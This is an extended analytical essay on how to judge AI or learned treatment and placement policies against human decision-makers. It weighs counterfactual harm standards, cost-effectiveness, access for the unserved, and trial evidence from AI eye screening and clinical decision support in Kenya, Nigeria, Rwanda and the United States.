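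With hindsight, it is easy to avoid making anyone worse off. Suppose the old policy placed ten refugees and six found work. If the algorithm leaves those six where they were and rearranges only the other four, the total cannot drop below six, and nobody who had a job loses it. New arrivals have no employment record yet, so Lee and colleagues used earlier groups to train a second model, which adjusts the predictions so that the algorithm tends to keep the old policy's placements for people likely to have found work under them. This makes harm to new arrivals less likely but does not rule it out.

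The results come from simulated refugees, based on public statistics from the UN refugee agency and other bodies. The method assumes that one refugee's chance of finding a job doesn't depend on who else is sent to the same town, which may not hold where there are few jobs. And because Lee and colleagues define harm by the group's total, a new group could pass even if some of its members missed out on jobs they would have found under the old policy.

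### When individual harm can be counted

The fraction negatively affected is easier to measure for diagnosis than for dosing or resettlement, because a doctor and a policy can read the same scan without changing what is on it. Once biopsies show the correct diagnoses, a hospital can calculate the share of scans that the doctor got right and the policy got wrong. That share measures how many patients would get a worse diagnosis from the policy, but not how many would end up in worse health, since some wrong diagnoses make no difference to treatment.

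Counting harmed cases is harder when the policy advises a doctor. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, examine software that shortens the list of possible answers and requires the expert to choose from what remains. The software harms a case if the expert would have been right alone but is wrong with the shorter list. They can measure this harm from the expert's unaided answers if they assume that removing wrong answers from a list never turns a correct choice into a wrong one. Harm then happens only when the expert was right and the software removed the right answer. Nobody can verify this assumption, and a weaker version that researchers can test gives only a range for the amount of harm. In their experiments, the most accurate setting was not the least harmful, so reducing harm meant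 giving up some accuracy.

### The argument for the individual standard

An average outcome can improve while some people end up worse off, and the case for refusing any individual loss starts from this fact. Kallus adds that even a change with no average effect should not be called harmless, because a sizeable group may be worse off.

The argument also needs the premise that a patient whom the doctors would have treated successfully is entitled to do no worse. This premise is not certain, because she might be entitled only to care as good as the doctors', rather than to the good result itself. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, observe that a physician may choose either of two accepted treatments with the same average results and still meet the standard of due care, even though some patients would have done better on the other one. Medical practice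 seems to recognise an entitlement to good care more than to a particular result.

A further premise is that one patient's gain does not make up for another's loss. Most people would accept this when the loser is known beforehand, and would agree that a hospital should not knowingly make one patient worse off to make two others better off. The premise is much less obvious when everyone shares the risk. If no patient on the ward can tell whether she will gain or lose, each has reason to prefer an 85% chance of success to an 80% chance.

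Finally, in this argument, causing a loss counts as worse than failing to prevent one. Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, give the example of a physician who thinks it worse to kill a patient with an experimental drug than to let one die on the standard treatment. Sarvet and Stensrud reply that withholding a drug from someone it would kill and giving it to someone it would save are symmetrical, since each saves a life. The distinction is particularly hard to draw for a hospital, because keeping the doctors is also a decision, and on the invented ward it leads to 5 fewer successes per 100 patients.

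Even with all these premises, the individual standard follows only if no gain, however large, can outweigh a loss. A more moderate hospital might give each harmed patient twice the weight of each patient helped. On the ward that goes from 80% to 85%, the policy helps 5 more patients per 100 than it harms, so under this weighting the switch is worthwhile if it harms fewer than 5 in 100. The trial results are consistent with any number harmed from 0 to 15 per 100, so the hospital cannot tell from them whether the policy passes.

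### It would block almost any improvement

It is nearly impossible to prove that a policy meets the individual standard. The upper limit on harm is min(p₀, 1 − p₁), which is zero only if the doctors never succeed or the policy never fails. If doctors succeed with 80% of patients and the policy with 99%, the policy could still be harming 1% of patients. Without an untestable assumption like the ones above, a regulator who demanded proof that nobody loses could approve only policies that never fail where people now sometimes succeed. This demand would also stop a ward from replacing a junior doctor with a senior one, because the senior doctor will fail with a few patients the junior would have treated successfully.

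Medicine does not follow such a rule either. The American physician Louis Lasagna, who helped rethink the Hippocratic Oath, wrote that taking "first, do no harm" literally would "deny important therapy to everyone", because only inert remedies are sure to harm nobody. The statistician Jonas Mikhaeil quotes this remark in a blog post, *The Application Matters* (2026), and notes that the maxim isn't in the Hippocratic Oath. The nearest passage in the Hippocratic writings tells physicians "to help, or at least to do no harm". Mikhaeil reads this as a commitment to respect each patient and doubts that any formula for choosing treatments can capture it, but adds that those who give harm extra weight do not propose avoiding it absolutely.

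### It favours whatever came first

Going back from the policy to the doctors would harm at least 5% of patients and perhaps 20%. The individual standard therefore protects whichever the ward started with, in this case the doctors. *Counterfactual harm* (2022), by Richens, Beard and Thompson, makes this dependence explicit by defining harm relative to a default action. The definition works with any default, so the choice of default needs a separate justification.

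Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, show how strange the results can be. You are about to play with a six-chamber gun that holds one bullet, and someone offers you a gun with seven chambers and one bullet instead. Your risk of death would fall from 1/6 to 1/7. If the two spins are independent, you would die with the first gun and survive with the second in 6 cases out of 42, and the reverse would happen in 5 out of 42. A rule that counts a death caused by switching as twice as bad as a life saved gives

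½ × 6/42 − 5/42 = −1/21

and so tells you to keep the more dangerous gun.

Koch and colleagues answer with a bail example that uses the same numbers. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released without bail and 6/7 would if they had to post cash bail. Under the same independence assumption, bail prevents a rearrest for about 14% of defendants and leads to one for about 12%. A judge might reasonably give more weight to the people the state has made worse off. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice, as long as the judge ranks whole sets of potential outcomes. Ranking only what actually happens can lead to inconsistent choices.

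The proof shows that the weighting isn't irrational, but not that anyone ought to adopt it. The bail example may be appealing for the simpler reason that cash bail burdens everyone who has to pay it or sit in jail, whether or not it changes their behaviour. A judge can count that burden as a cost of the decision without asking what each defendant would have done otherwise. Koch and colleagues note that a large enough cost on one option produces the same ranking.

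### Human decisions are partly a lottery

The individual standard compares the policy with what would have happened to each patient under current practice, but that outcome may not be fixed. It could depend on which doctor was on duty, how tired she was and which patient she saw just before. Suppose a ward replaces its doctors with an exact copy of them, both treat 80% of patients successfully, and each patient's outcomes under the two are independent and purely a matter of chance. Then treatment would succeed under the original and fail under the copy for 16% of patients (0.8 × 0.2), so current practice would fail the individual standard when compared with itself.

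Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, go further and doubt that potential outcomes exist in any useful sense. They argue that a patient has a definite Y(0) and Y(1) only if her future is determined, and that even then nobody has the information needed to predict it. *Causal Counterfactuals Reconsidered* (2025) proposes a compromise in which counterfactual claims can be meaningful even if the world is not fully deterministic.

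Some of the variation between patients comes from lasting differences rather than luck, however. Gelman and Mikhaeil contrast the roulette players with people bitten by a snake. One antidote fails in the 1/6 of people with a certain genetic condition, and another fails in the 1/7 with a different, unrelated condition. The numbers are the same as for the guns, but switching from the first antidote to the second would kill particular people whom the first would have saved. For cases of pure chance, Gelman and Mikhaeil suggest working out each person's probability of survival before comparing the options. Everyone's chance rises from 5/6 to 6/7 with the seven-chamber gun, so the switch harms nobody. Koch and colleagues object that there is more than one way to work out these probabilities and that, under mild conditions, using them removes the special weight the rule was supposed to give to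 harm.

### Each person's expected outcome

If so, it may be better to give up the special weight and ask a question that data can answer. Sarvet and Stensrud define *interventionist harm* as giving a person a treatment whose expected outcome, given that person's relevant features, is worse than the alternative's. Applied to a learned policy, the requirement is

E[Y | policy decides, x] ≥ E[Y | current practice, x] for every x

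where x is what is known about the person before the decision. This still concerns the individual, since a large gain for other patients cannot excuse a lower expected outcome for her. It also avoids the objections above. A better gun passes, a copy of the present service passes, and neither option gets credit for having come first.

Dawid and Senn point out that choosing the better expected outcome for each patient also produces the most recoveries that the available information allows. Any rule that departs from this approach to avoid counterfactual harm will lead to fewer recoveries, and they "find it hard to construe" that as ethical. Sarvet and Stensrud make the same point about deaths. They add that no patient could find out whether the stricter rule had protected her, so nobody could check whether it was working.

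The requirement is a group standard applied to the narrowest groups that the hospital can distinguish, so how strict it is depends on which features x includes. On ward A, if the hospital hasn't measured the feature that divides the patients, it sees everyone go from 80% to 85%, and the policy passes. If it has measured that feature, it sees half the patients drop from 100% to 70%, and the policy fails. This gives a supplier a reason not to measure such features. The standard therefore needs to come with a duty to collect features that are cheap to measure and likely to matter, such as kidney function on an insulin ward.

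It is also unclear whether to calculate a patient's expected risk before or after the rota is known. On the ward discussed earlier, the policy made slightly fewer errors than the average doctor but more than twice as many as the senior doctor. Before the rota is known, every patient can expect the policy to be slightly safer, but a patient who knows that the senior doctor is on duty cannot. Most patients have done nothing to deserve the senior doctor, which is a reason to judge the policy before the rota is known. But if some patients always see the senior doctor because they are the most seriously ill, that is a fact about them and should be included in x.

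### The dispute over counterfactual harm in medicine

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist known for work on causation, thinks that expected outcomes leave out something patients need to know. Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, imagine a trial in which 10% of patients die with the drug and 10% die without it. The drug may have no effect on who dies, or it may save 10% and kill another 10%. They argue that if the drug also relieves pain, everyone would take it in the first case, but many would hesitate in the second. Dawid and Senn's reasoning suggests that a patient who can't tell which group she is in has no reason to hesitate, because she faces a 10% risk of death in either case. The two cases are very different for a researcher, though, because in the second there is something to find that would separate the people the drug saves from those it kills.

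Mueller and Pearl's main example combines a drug trial with a survey of people who chose for themselves whether to take the drug. In the trial, 49% of both men and women survive with the drug and 21% without it. In the survey, 70% of each sex take the drug. Among men, 70% of those who take it survive, as do 70% of those who avoid it. Among women, 27% of those who take it survive, compared with 70% of those who avoid it.

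Men who choose the drug and survive make up 0.7 × 0.7, or 49%, of all men. The trial found that 49% of men survive when everyone gets the drug, so the men who would avoid it would all die if they were given it. Men who avoid the drug and survive make up 0.3 × 0.7, or 21%, of all men. This equals the survival rate when no one gets the drug, so the men who would choose it would all die without it. The same steps give the figures for women.

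| | Share | Survive with the drug | Survive without it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men who would choose it | 70% | 70% | 0% |
| Men who would avoid it | 30% | 0% | 70% |
| Women who would choose it | 70% | 27% | 0% |
| Women who would avoid it | 30% | 100% | 70% |

In Mueller and Pearl's example, a drug saves 49% of men and kills 21%, while it saves 28% of women and kills none. The trial alone showed no difference between the sexes. Mueller and Pearl conclude that decision-makers need counterfactual reasoning.

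Sarvet and Stensrud (2024), in *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"*, reply that the comparison was unfair because only the counterfactual analysis used the survey. The choice a patient would make is a fact about him, like his age. Among men who would avoid the drug, it raises the death rate by 70 percentage points, which is harm in the interventionist sense. They prove more generally that, given the same data from a trial and a survey of the same population, one analysis detects harm exactly when the other does. The interventionist analysis also shows which men to leave untreated. If each man gets what he would have chosen, 70% survive instead of 49%.

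The rejoinder seems right about detecting harm, but it doesn't settle how much weight harm should have when some people in a group gain, others lose, and nobody can tell them apart, as in the roulette example. The theory is also further from practice than either side's confident tone suggests. The figures are invented, and they give an exact answer only because the men in the example are remarkably good at avoiding the choice that would certainly kill them. *Counterfactual harm: a counter-argument* notes that most work on counterfactual harm considers only two treatments and two outcomes, whereas an insulin policy chooses among many doses.

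Like the men's choices in the example, a doctor's intended decision can reveal something that isn't in the records. Sarvet and Stensrud show that adding such intentions as a feature never makes the expected outcome worse and may improve it. A hospital could ask its doctors to write down the dose they would give before they see the policy's dose, then compare results separately for patients whose doctors intended to give much less insulin than the policy recommended. Once the policy fully replaces doctors, nobody records an intended dose, so the hospital loses that information and can no longer check whether it mattered.

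### Why small groups are hard to check

Researchers can in principle test the group standard by comparing averages within any group they can identify, but in practice small groups have too few patients. Suppose the doctors and the policy each succeed with 80% of a group. To have an 80% chance of ruling out a loss of more than 5 percentage points (the non-inferiority margin), the hospital needs about 2,000 patients from that group, half of them on the policy. A trial covering a whole ward could reach that number in a few years, but if the group makes up 2% of patients, the trial would have to include 100,000 people. With only 20 patients from the group on each side, even equal success rates in the trial would be compatible with a policy that fails an extra quarter of the group.

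The number of groups also grows quickly with the number of features. Ten yes-or-no features, such as kidney failure, pregnancy and steroid treatment, define 1,024 combinations, so a hospital with 10,000 patients would average fewer than ten per combination. If features such as weight and age are measured precisely, almost every patient is unique. Lee and colleagues make the same point about refugees: without assumptions about how outcomes vary, even unlimited data would not be enough to determine each individual's probability of finding a job. Analysts can borrow information from similar patients, but the result for a rare group then depends partly on assuming what is in question, that its members respond as the others do.

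Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If a policy is exactly as good as the doctors in 20 separate groups, and each test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly finding it worse, there is a 40% chance that at least one group will appear to be harmed. A hospital that rejected policies whenever this happened would reject many good ones, but one that dismissed every such result as chance would miss real harm.

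The usual compromise is to name a few groups before the trial for which there is a medical reason to expect problems, and to recruit extra patients from them. An insulin trial might name patients with kidney failure, who clear insulin slowly. This protects people whose problems somebody foresaw. For groups too rare to test, the hospital has to decide whether to use the policy without knowing how well it works for them. If doctors keep treating these patients, the policy cannot harm them, but they also miss any benefit, and the hospital never collects the evidence that could change its decision.

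## Whether cost and access should count

When a group of patients is too rare to test the policy on, a hospital can leave those patients to their doctors. But many people have no doctor, and Lambert's rule does not depend on whether they would otherwise go untreated.

Suppose a district has 100 patients with the same illness. Its doctors have time for 40 of them and treat 90% of those successfully. The other 60 get no care and stay ill. A learned policy could treat all 100, with 85% success. If the policy takes over, successes rise from 36 to 85, but the success rate for the patients who used to see a doctor falls from 90% to 85%. The policy fails Lambert's rule if the non-inferiority margin is less than 5 percentage points.

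### Three ways to introduce the policy

The district could replace the doctors with the policy, keep the doctors for their current patients and use the policy for everyone else, or let all patients choose. In the last row of the table, 10 of the 40 patients with a doctor switch to the policy because it is available in the evening, and 10 patients who had no doctor take their places.

| Arrangement | Successes among the 40 with a doctor today | Successes among the 60 without | Total |
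| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Today | 36 | 0 | 36 |
| Full replacement | 34 | 51 | 85 |
| Policy only for the unserved | 36 | 51 | 87 |
| Free choice | 35.5 | 51.5 | 87 |

Full replacement helps the 60 no more than the second arrangement does, and it results in two fewer successes among the other 40. Access is therefore a reason to add the policy, but not to remove the doctors. The only remaining reason to remove them is their cost.

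Free choice does as well as the second arrangement and lets patients trade a little quality for convenience. It works only if patients know both success rates and can really get either service. They don't have much choice if a clinic offers the policy today but a doctor only in three months.

Both of the better arrangements depend on the doctors staying. Suppose the health ministry sees that the policy works and halves the doctors' places, from 40 to 20. Total successes fall only from 87 to 86, so the ministry could overlook that 20 people have each lost 5 percentage points. The loss is greater if the policy relies on human help. If 15 of every 85 successes depend on a specialist who takes the cases the policy refers, and the ministry closes the specialist's clinic too, the policy's success rate drops to 70%. Patients who had a 90% chance with a doctor would lose 20 points.

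The example also shows why counting only total successes is dangerous. A policy that succeeded with 40% of patients would beat today's total of 36, so a ministry that looked only at the total could use the policy to replace doctors who succeed with 90% of their patients.

### Why quality might come first

In many health systems, the hospital or insurer saves the money and the patient bears the loss. If a private hospital replaces its doctors with the district's policy and premiums stay the same, its wage bill falls, but patients pay as much for an 85% chance of success as they did for a 90% chance. In a tax-funded service, the savings may fund other care for patients, but this isn't guaranteed. Two clinicians complain in The Nation (2026) that medical meetings discuss how well AI performs far more often than who profits from it.

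Scarcity is also partly a choice, because governments decide how many doctors to train, what to pay them and where to post them. *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) cites a large randomised trial in Nigeria in which sending one extra doctor to a public clinic improved the quality of care and patients' outcomes. *Solidarity or Segregation?* (Barnhart, Comerci and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 150 rural hospitals in the United States have closed or stopped inpatient care since 2010. If a health service may cut its doctors and then compare a learned policy with no care at all, its own cuts make it easier for the policy to pass.

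This is a good argument about what governments should do, but a weaker one about what to offer a patient tonight, because the patient can't be treated by a doctor the government could have trained ten years ago but didn't.

A cheap substitute may also displace the human service it was meant to supplement, as in the district whose ministry halved the doctors' places. Barnhart and colleagues expect health chatbots to encourage political complacency and delay investment in clinics, staff and insurance coverage. They present this as a plausible risk that no one has yet measured.

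A health service can accept all of these arguments and still consider access. They support reporting quality separately, so that everyone can see that the comparison is between 85 and 90 for some patients and between 85 and zero for others. Lambert goes further and makes quality a condition that no gain in access can override.

### When the alternative is nothing

The doctor's 90% success rate does not help the district's 60 untreated patients. Withholding the policy from them may protect other people from losing their doctors, but it denies each untreated patient an 85% chance of recovery. It is hard to justify leaving the worst-off patients untreated for the sake of that protection, especially if the district could protect the doctors' jobs directly.

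People in global health debated this long before learned policies. *The ethics of expanding access to cheaper, less effective treatments* (Persad and Emanuel, 2016) discusses two HIV drugs. Tenofovir-based treatment cost about $150 per person per year. Stavudine-based treatment cost about $60 but had worse side effects, including nerve damage. Of 35 million people with HIV, at most 15 million were getting treatment. At those prices, the money needed to give 15 million people tenofovir would have bought stavudine for 37.5 million, more than everyone with the disease.

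Persad and Emanuel defend providing the cheaper drug because doing so produces more health for the money and gives priority to untreated patients, who are the worst off. They argue that it also reduces inequality, because the gap between a treated and an untreated patient is much wider than the gap between patients on different drugs. In the district, the policy would shrink the gap in success rates from 90 points to 5. They later made the same case for a diagnostic test, defending cervical screening in Botswana that is considerably cheaper than the screening women get in Chicago.

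One objection is that the world has enough money to give everyone the better drug. Persad and Emanuel agree, but point out that insisting on the best leaves millions untreated until someone provides the money. Another objection is that refusing the cheaper drug pressures companies to cut the price of the better one. Persad and Emanuel reply that this may not work, and that denying people treatment as a bargaining tactic is manipulative.

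The critics had a point about prices, though. In 2023 the Global Fund, which buys medicines for poor countries, announced that it would pay less than $45 a year for a newer combination that includes tenofovir. The better treatment had become cheaper than stavudine was when Persad and Emanuel were writing. This shows that a compromise can outlast the shortage that justified it, though not that withholding stavudine would have brought the price down any sooner. *Urgently Creating the Better in Global Health*, a reply by a global health practitioner, accepts second-best treatment in some places and at some times but warns that "the good may become the enemy of the better".

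The claim that a policy is better than nothing also needs evidence. People without a doctor may recover by themselves, ask a pharmacist or travel to a hospital when they get worse. If 30 of the district's 60 unserved patients would have recovered anyway, the policy adds 21 successes among them, not 51. It could also do harm if it leads people to stay at home. Barnhart and colleagues cite a test of ChatGPT Health, a chatbot feature that OpenAI launched in January 2026. Its advice was not urgent enough in 51.6% of true emergencies. In some of these, it recommended seeking care within 24 to 48 hours instead of going straight to the emergency department. Someone who would otherwise have gone there at once would have been better off without the chatbot.

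If we compare the policy with the care each patient would otherwise get, it should have to match the district's doctors before it replaces them. To treat people who have no doctor, it should only have to do better than whatever they do now. Lambert's wording doesn't allow for this distinction, although it is meant to prevent adopting computer doctors too early, and that danger comes mostly from replacing existing doctors.

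### The AZT trials and the Declaration of Helsinki

Medical researchers argued over the same two comparators in the 1990s. In 1994, a trial in the United States and France showed that the drug AZT could prevent mothers from passing HIV to their babies. Women took it during pregnancy and received it by drip during labour, and their babies took it for six weeks. The share of infected babies fell from 25.5% to 8.3%. But the treatment cost about $800, and few clinics in Africa or Asia could deliver it. Researchers therefore began testing shorter, cheaper courses there, and most of these trials gave the control group a placebo.

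Peter Lurie and Sidney Wolfe of Public Citizen, an American campaign group, attacked the trials in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1997. They argued that researchers already knew AZT worked and should therefore compare the short course with the long one instead of letting babies in the control group become infected. Harold Varmus and David Satcher, who led the two US government agencies that funded many of the trials, replied that the women would have had no AZT outside the trial, and that their governments needed to know whether the short course was better than no treatment.

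In a later placebo-controlled trial in Thailand, the short course halved transmission, from 18.9% to 9.4%. Another Thai trial compared different lengths of treatment, as the critics had wanted, and stopped giving the shortest course after 10.5% of babies in that group were infected, compared with 4.1% in the longest-course group. A country that could afford only the short course had good reason to use it, because it was much better than no treatment, but had no reason to call it equivalent to the best treatment available.

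The dispute affected the Declaration of Helsinki, the World Medical Association's statement of ethical principles for medical research. The 2000 revision said researchers should test new methods against the best current ones. *Standards of Care in Global Health* (2017) describes the fierce debate about resources in the years around that revision and treats Persad and Emanuel's argument as a continuation of it.

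The latest revision of the Declaration of Helsinki, from October 2024, still requires a comparison with the best proven treatment, with two exceptions. Researchers may use a placebo or no treatment if no proven treatment exists. They may also use something less than the best if there are compelling scientific reasons and doing so adds no risk of serious or irreversible harm to participants. The placebo-controlled AZT trials would be very hard to defend under this text, because HIV infection is a serious harm. So would a trial that gave an insulin policy to half the patients in a poor district and left the other half without insulin.

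The Declaration covers research, not ordinary care. On a strict reading, a health ministry may therefore introduce a policy in every village that has no doctor, but may not run a trial that leaves some of those villages without it. The ministry would learn much less from introducing it everywhere. It could partly solve this problem by comparing the policy with visiting doctors, which would also show how much quality of care the villages give up by relying on the policy instead of a doctor.

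### Cheaper but slightly worse

Health economists have a standard way to weigh savings against a loss of health. They plot a new treatment on the *cost-effectiveness plane*, with its extra effect on the horizontal axis and its extra cost on the vertical one, both relative to current care. *A Systematic Review of WTA-WTP Disparity for Dental Interventions* describes the plane's four quadrants.

| Quadrant | Compared with current care | Usual decision |
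| --- | --- | --- |
| South-east | Better and cheaper | Adopt |
| North-west | Worse and dearer | Reject |
| North-east | Better but dearer | Depends on the price of the extra health |
| South-west | Worse but cheaper | Depends on the savings for each unit of health lost |

For the last two rows, economists calculate the *incremental cost-effectiveness ratio*, the difference in cost divided by the difference in effect, and compare it with a threshold. They usually measure health in *quality-adjusted life years* (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year in poor health as less.

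Take a larger district, with 1,000 patients, 400 of whom see a doctor. If the policy replaces the doctors for those 400, there will be 20 fewer successes. Suppose each success is worth half a QALY and the policy saves £1,500 per patient. The ratio is then

−£600,000 / −10 QALYs = £60,000 saved per QALY lost

A low ratio is good for a treatment that improves health, because each QALY gained costs little, but a high ratio is good for one that reduces health, because each QALY lost saves a lot of money. If the health service can gain a QALY elsewhere for £20,000 (an illustrative threshold), the £600,000 would buy 30 QALYs. The service would lose 10 QALYs and gain 30, so by this method it should replace the doctors.

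The method uses the policy's savings to justify a loss of quality, which Lambert's rule forbids. It also assumes that somebody spends the savings on health. If the hospital's owners keep the £600,000, patients have lost 10 QALYs and gained nothing. Even if the money is spent on health, the 400 patients who bear the loss may not be the ones who benefit from the 30 QALYs.

### Why people ask more to give up health than they would pay for it

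Many people would also reject the threshold itself. A patient might refuse to pay £500 to raise her chance of success from 85% to 90%, but also refuse to accept £500 to let it drop from 90% to 85%. The most she would pay for the gain is her *willingness to pay*, and the least she would take for the loss is her *willingness to accept*. In surveys about health, willingness to accept is often higher.

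There are several likely reasons. Income limits what people can pay but not what they can ask for. People tend to mind a loss more than they value a gain of the same size. Money is also a poor substitute for health, and someone who agrees to worse care may feel responsible if it goes badly.

Most economists draw the threshold on the cost-effectiveness plane as one straight line through the origin, so that a QALY has the same price whether the service gains or loses it. *A systematic review of the willingness-to-accept and willingness-to-pay disparities in empirical studies* explains that if people need more compensation for a loss, the line should be steeper in the south-west quadrant. If the threshold for losses is £80,000 instead of £20,000, the district keeps its doctors, because the policy saves only £60,000 per QALY lost.

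*Caveat emptor NICE*, a paper addressed to the body that judges whether treatments are good value for England's health service, argues against the kink, the use of different thresholds for health losses and gains. People don't know which illnesses they and their families will get. Someone who is as likely to be among those who lose 10 QALYs as among those who gain 30 has good reason to want the same threshold applied to both.

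Like the rule that nobody may end up worse off, the kink favours whichever service came first. If the policy had come first and the district were considering hiring doctors, the doctors would cost £60,000 per QALY gained. That is above the £20,000 threshold, so the district would keep the policy.

Some of the reluctance to give up health should still count. A patient who has seen the same doctor for ten years loses a relationship as well as 5 points of health, and she may have chosen where to live because of that doctor. If somebody measures these other losses, an economist can count them directly, which seems better than raising the threshold for every loss of health.

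### Autonomous eye screening

The best trials of access concern diabetic retinopathy, damage to the back of the eye that can cause blindness. A camera operator photographs the retina, and software makes a diagnosis without a person checking it. The software therefore replaces people in diagnosing the disease, but people still treat it.

*Autonomous artificial intelligence increases screening and follow-up for diabetic retinopathy in youth* (Wolf, Channa and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial that randomly assigned 164 young Americans with diabetes to either an AI eye exam at their diabetes clinic or a referral to an eye specialist plus education about why the exam mattered. LSHTM's *Artificial Intelligence for DR detection in LMICs* describes a much larger trial, which enrolled 2,378 people at 24 hospitals in Tanzania. The review *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial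 intelligence-assisted care pathways* (Leigh, Sherrington and colleagues, 2026) includes a trial in Rwanda that used AI to identify everyone who needed a referral and varied only how soon they were told.

| Trial | What the control group got | What researchers measured | AI group | Control group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Referral to a specialist, with education | Completed an eye exam within six months | 100% | 22% |
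| Tanzania | A health worker's reading of the photographs, with results by phone weeks later | Saw a specialist within eight weeks, among those who needed to | 35.9% | 18.2% |
| Rwanda | Results after human grading, three to five days later | Attended after a referral | 51.5% | 39.6% |

All three trials measured whether people attended, not whether they kept their sight. Early treatment can prevent blindness, so better attendance probably saves some people's sight, but how many depends on how many of the extra people who attended had serious disease and received treatment.

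The 100% in the American trial is less surprising than it looks, because the participants had their AI exam at a clinic they were already attending. Similar numbers of people went on to see an eye specialist, 16 of 81 in the AI group and 18 of 82 in the control group. None of the 18 had the disease, while all 16 had received an abnormal AI result. The AI exam therefore made better use of specialists' time by sending them patients who were more likely to have the disease. But according to a retina specialist's review of the photographs, the software wrongly flagged about 21% of healthy participants, which implies that roughly 15 of its 25 abnormal results were mistakes.

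The Tanzanian trial compared the AI with an existing human service, and people in the AI group who saw a specialist did so after an average of 10.9 days instead of 36.9. But they also received their results face to face, with counselling, while the control group got a phone call. The trial tested these changes together, so the software's accuracy may have had little to do with the improvement. In the Rwandan trial, quicker results alone raised attendance by about 12 percentage points, though the interval only just excludes no effect. A human grader in the room could presumably have achieved the same, but the software has the advantage that a clinic can afford to have it there all day.

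Leigh and colleagues pooled these American and Rwandan results with four non-randomised studies and found that AI screening raised attendance by 24 points on average. The gain was 37 to 42 points where the alternative was to refer everyone with diabetes for an eye exam, and 12 to 24 points where people already graded photographs. They rate the certainty of this evidence as low, because the size of the effect varied widely between studies and researchers may have left less favourable results unpublished. Two of the studies also added phone calls or text reminders, which makes it harder to attribute the gain to the software alone. Even so, the results are consistent with the policy mostly filling gaps in care, so that a service that already works well has less to gain from it.

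In another randomised trial, *Autonomous artificial intelligence increases real-world specialist clinic productivity in a cluster-randomized trial*, Abramoff, Whitestone and colleagues (2023) measured the productivity of specialist clinics, which again reflects capacity rather than eyesight.

### AI in clinics short of doctors

Studies of general medical care have mostly tested AI as an adviser to health workers with less training than doctors. They therefore measure whether AI improves the care people already get, not whether it reaches people who get none.

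Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues report the largest trial in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. It covered 9,691 patients at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi, Kenya, where clinical officers with three years' training see patients without a doctor. Half of the officers had a language model check their notes and warn them about possible mistakes, and the other half worked without it. Independent experts rated the AI group's notes, diagnoses and treatment plans more highly.

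Patients' health did not clearly improve. Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the uncertainty interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. In NPR's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians*, one of the researchers says that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people because failures are so rare.

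Running the model cost about 4 cents per patient. If it prevented five failures per 1,000 patients, which is the researchers' best estimate, each prevented failure cost about $8, before counting software and training. At that price, a clinic might reasonably use the model without waiting for proof that it works, provided it is safe. Low cost should count here because nobody has to give up a doctor to get the model. The model was GPT-4o, which is much weaker than those available at the end of 2026.

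Abaluck and colleagues tested a language model's advice at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. Community health workers wrote a care plan for each patient, then revised it after reading the model's comments. A doctor examined and treated the same patient, and later judged both plans without knowing which was which. The workers liked the advice and changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients. Academic doctors who read the notes afterwards also preferred the revised plans. But the doctors who had examined the patients saw little or no improvement, and laboratory tests for three common conditions did not show that the advice helped workers detect more cases.

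The study could not measure health outcomes, because every patient got the doctor's treatment. Its main lesson is that notes can improve while decisions don't, because a reviewer who only reads the notes can't notice a symptom that the health worker failed to write down. The same doubt applies to the better notes in Kenya and to *Large language models for frontline healthcare support in low resource settings* (2026), in which AI answered Rwandan health workers' questions better and far more cheaply than local clinicians did. That paper measured the quality of the answers, not what happened to the patients.

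None of these studies reports how many additional people received care, but Akido Labs, a Californian company that treats homeless people, gives a figure for its doctors' capacity. Its outreach workers interview patients using questions that an AI system suggests, and a doctor reviews the system's diagnosis and prescriptions remotely, usually the same day. LAist's *Can AI help make unhoused Californians healthier?* reports the company's claim that each of its doctors can now look after about 350 patients, up from 200 before they had the system. Akido has not shown that patients are as healthy under the larger caseload.

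### A second tier of care

One objection to relying on the capacity figures would hold even if every untreated patient gained. Barnhart and colleagues worry that some people would see a clinician who uses AI while others had only a chatbot. Poorer patients would get worse care and have less chance of anyone catching a mistake. Brett Feldman, who directs street medicine at the University of Southern California, described a homeless patient with scabies to CalMatters, which first published the article on Akido. The usual treatment is a wash, but the patient had nowhere to shower, so Feldman prescribed tablets and then had to work out how to get him the second dose a week later. Feldman doubts that an AI system, or a doctor who had never met the patient, would have known to consider any of this.

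One reply is that there are two tiers already, and the lower one is often no care at all. In one survey, nearly a quarter of homeless Californians had been unable to get medical care they needed in the previous six months. For them, the relevant comparison is with whatever help they can find today, not with a visit from Feldman. This reply is strong for people who see nobody, but it doesn't cover a homeless patient who used to see a doctor in person and now sees an outreach worker with a tablet. For that patient, the change is partial replacement, and the company should have to show that care hasn't got worse.

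Another reply is that the poor usually suffer from getting technology too late. Sam Amirfar, an administrator at a hospital for low-income patients in Brooklyn, describes this pattern with electronic records, diagnostic technology and telemedicine. *Will AI Widen or Close the Disparity Gap* (Amirfar, 2025) expresses the fear that AI will repeat it, with insurers using AI to deny claims while poorer hospitals struggle to afford comparable systems. Requiring a policy to match the best doctors before anyone may use it could make this worse, since wealthy patients already have those doctors and can wait.

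The American eye trial suggests that both sides may be right about different stages of care. Before the trial, participants who had never had an eye exam were more likely to be Black and to have low household incomes. Everyone assigned to the AI exam received it, so those gaps in screening disappeared. But among the 25 people with an abnormal result, the nine who did not see a specialist were more likely to be Black and to have Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. With so few people, this difference could be due to chance. However, a cheap exam does not reduce the cost of travelling to a specialist or taking a day off work. In Tanzania, almost two thirds of the people who needed a specialist had not seen one after eight weeks.

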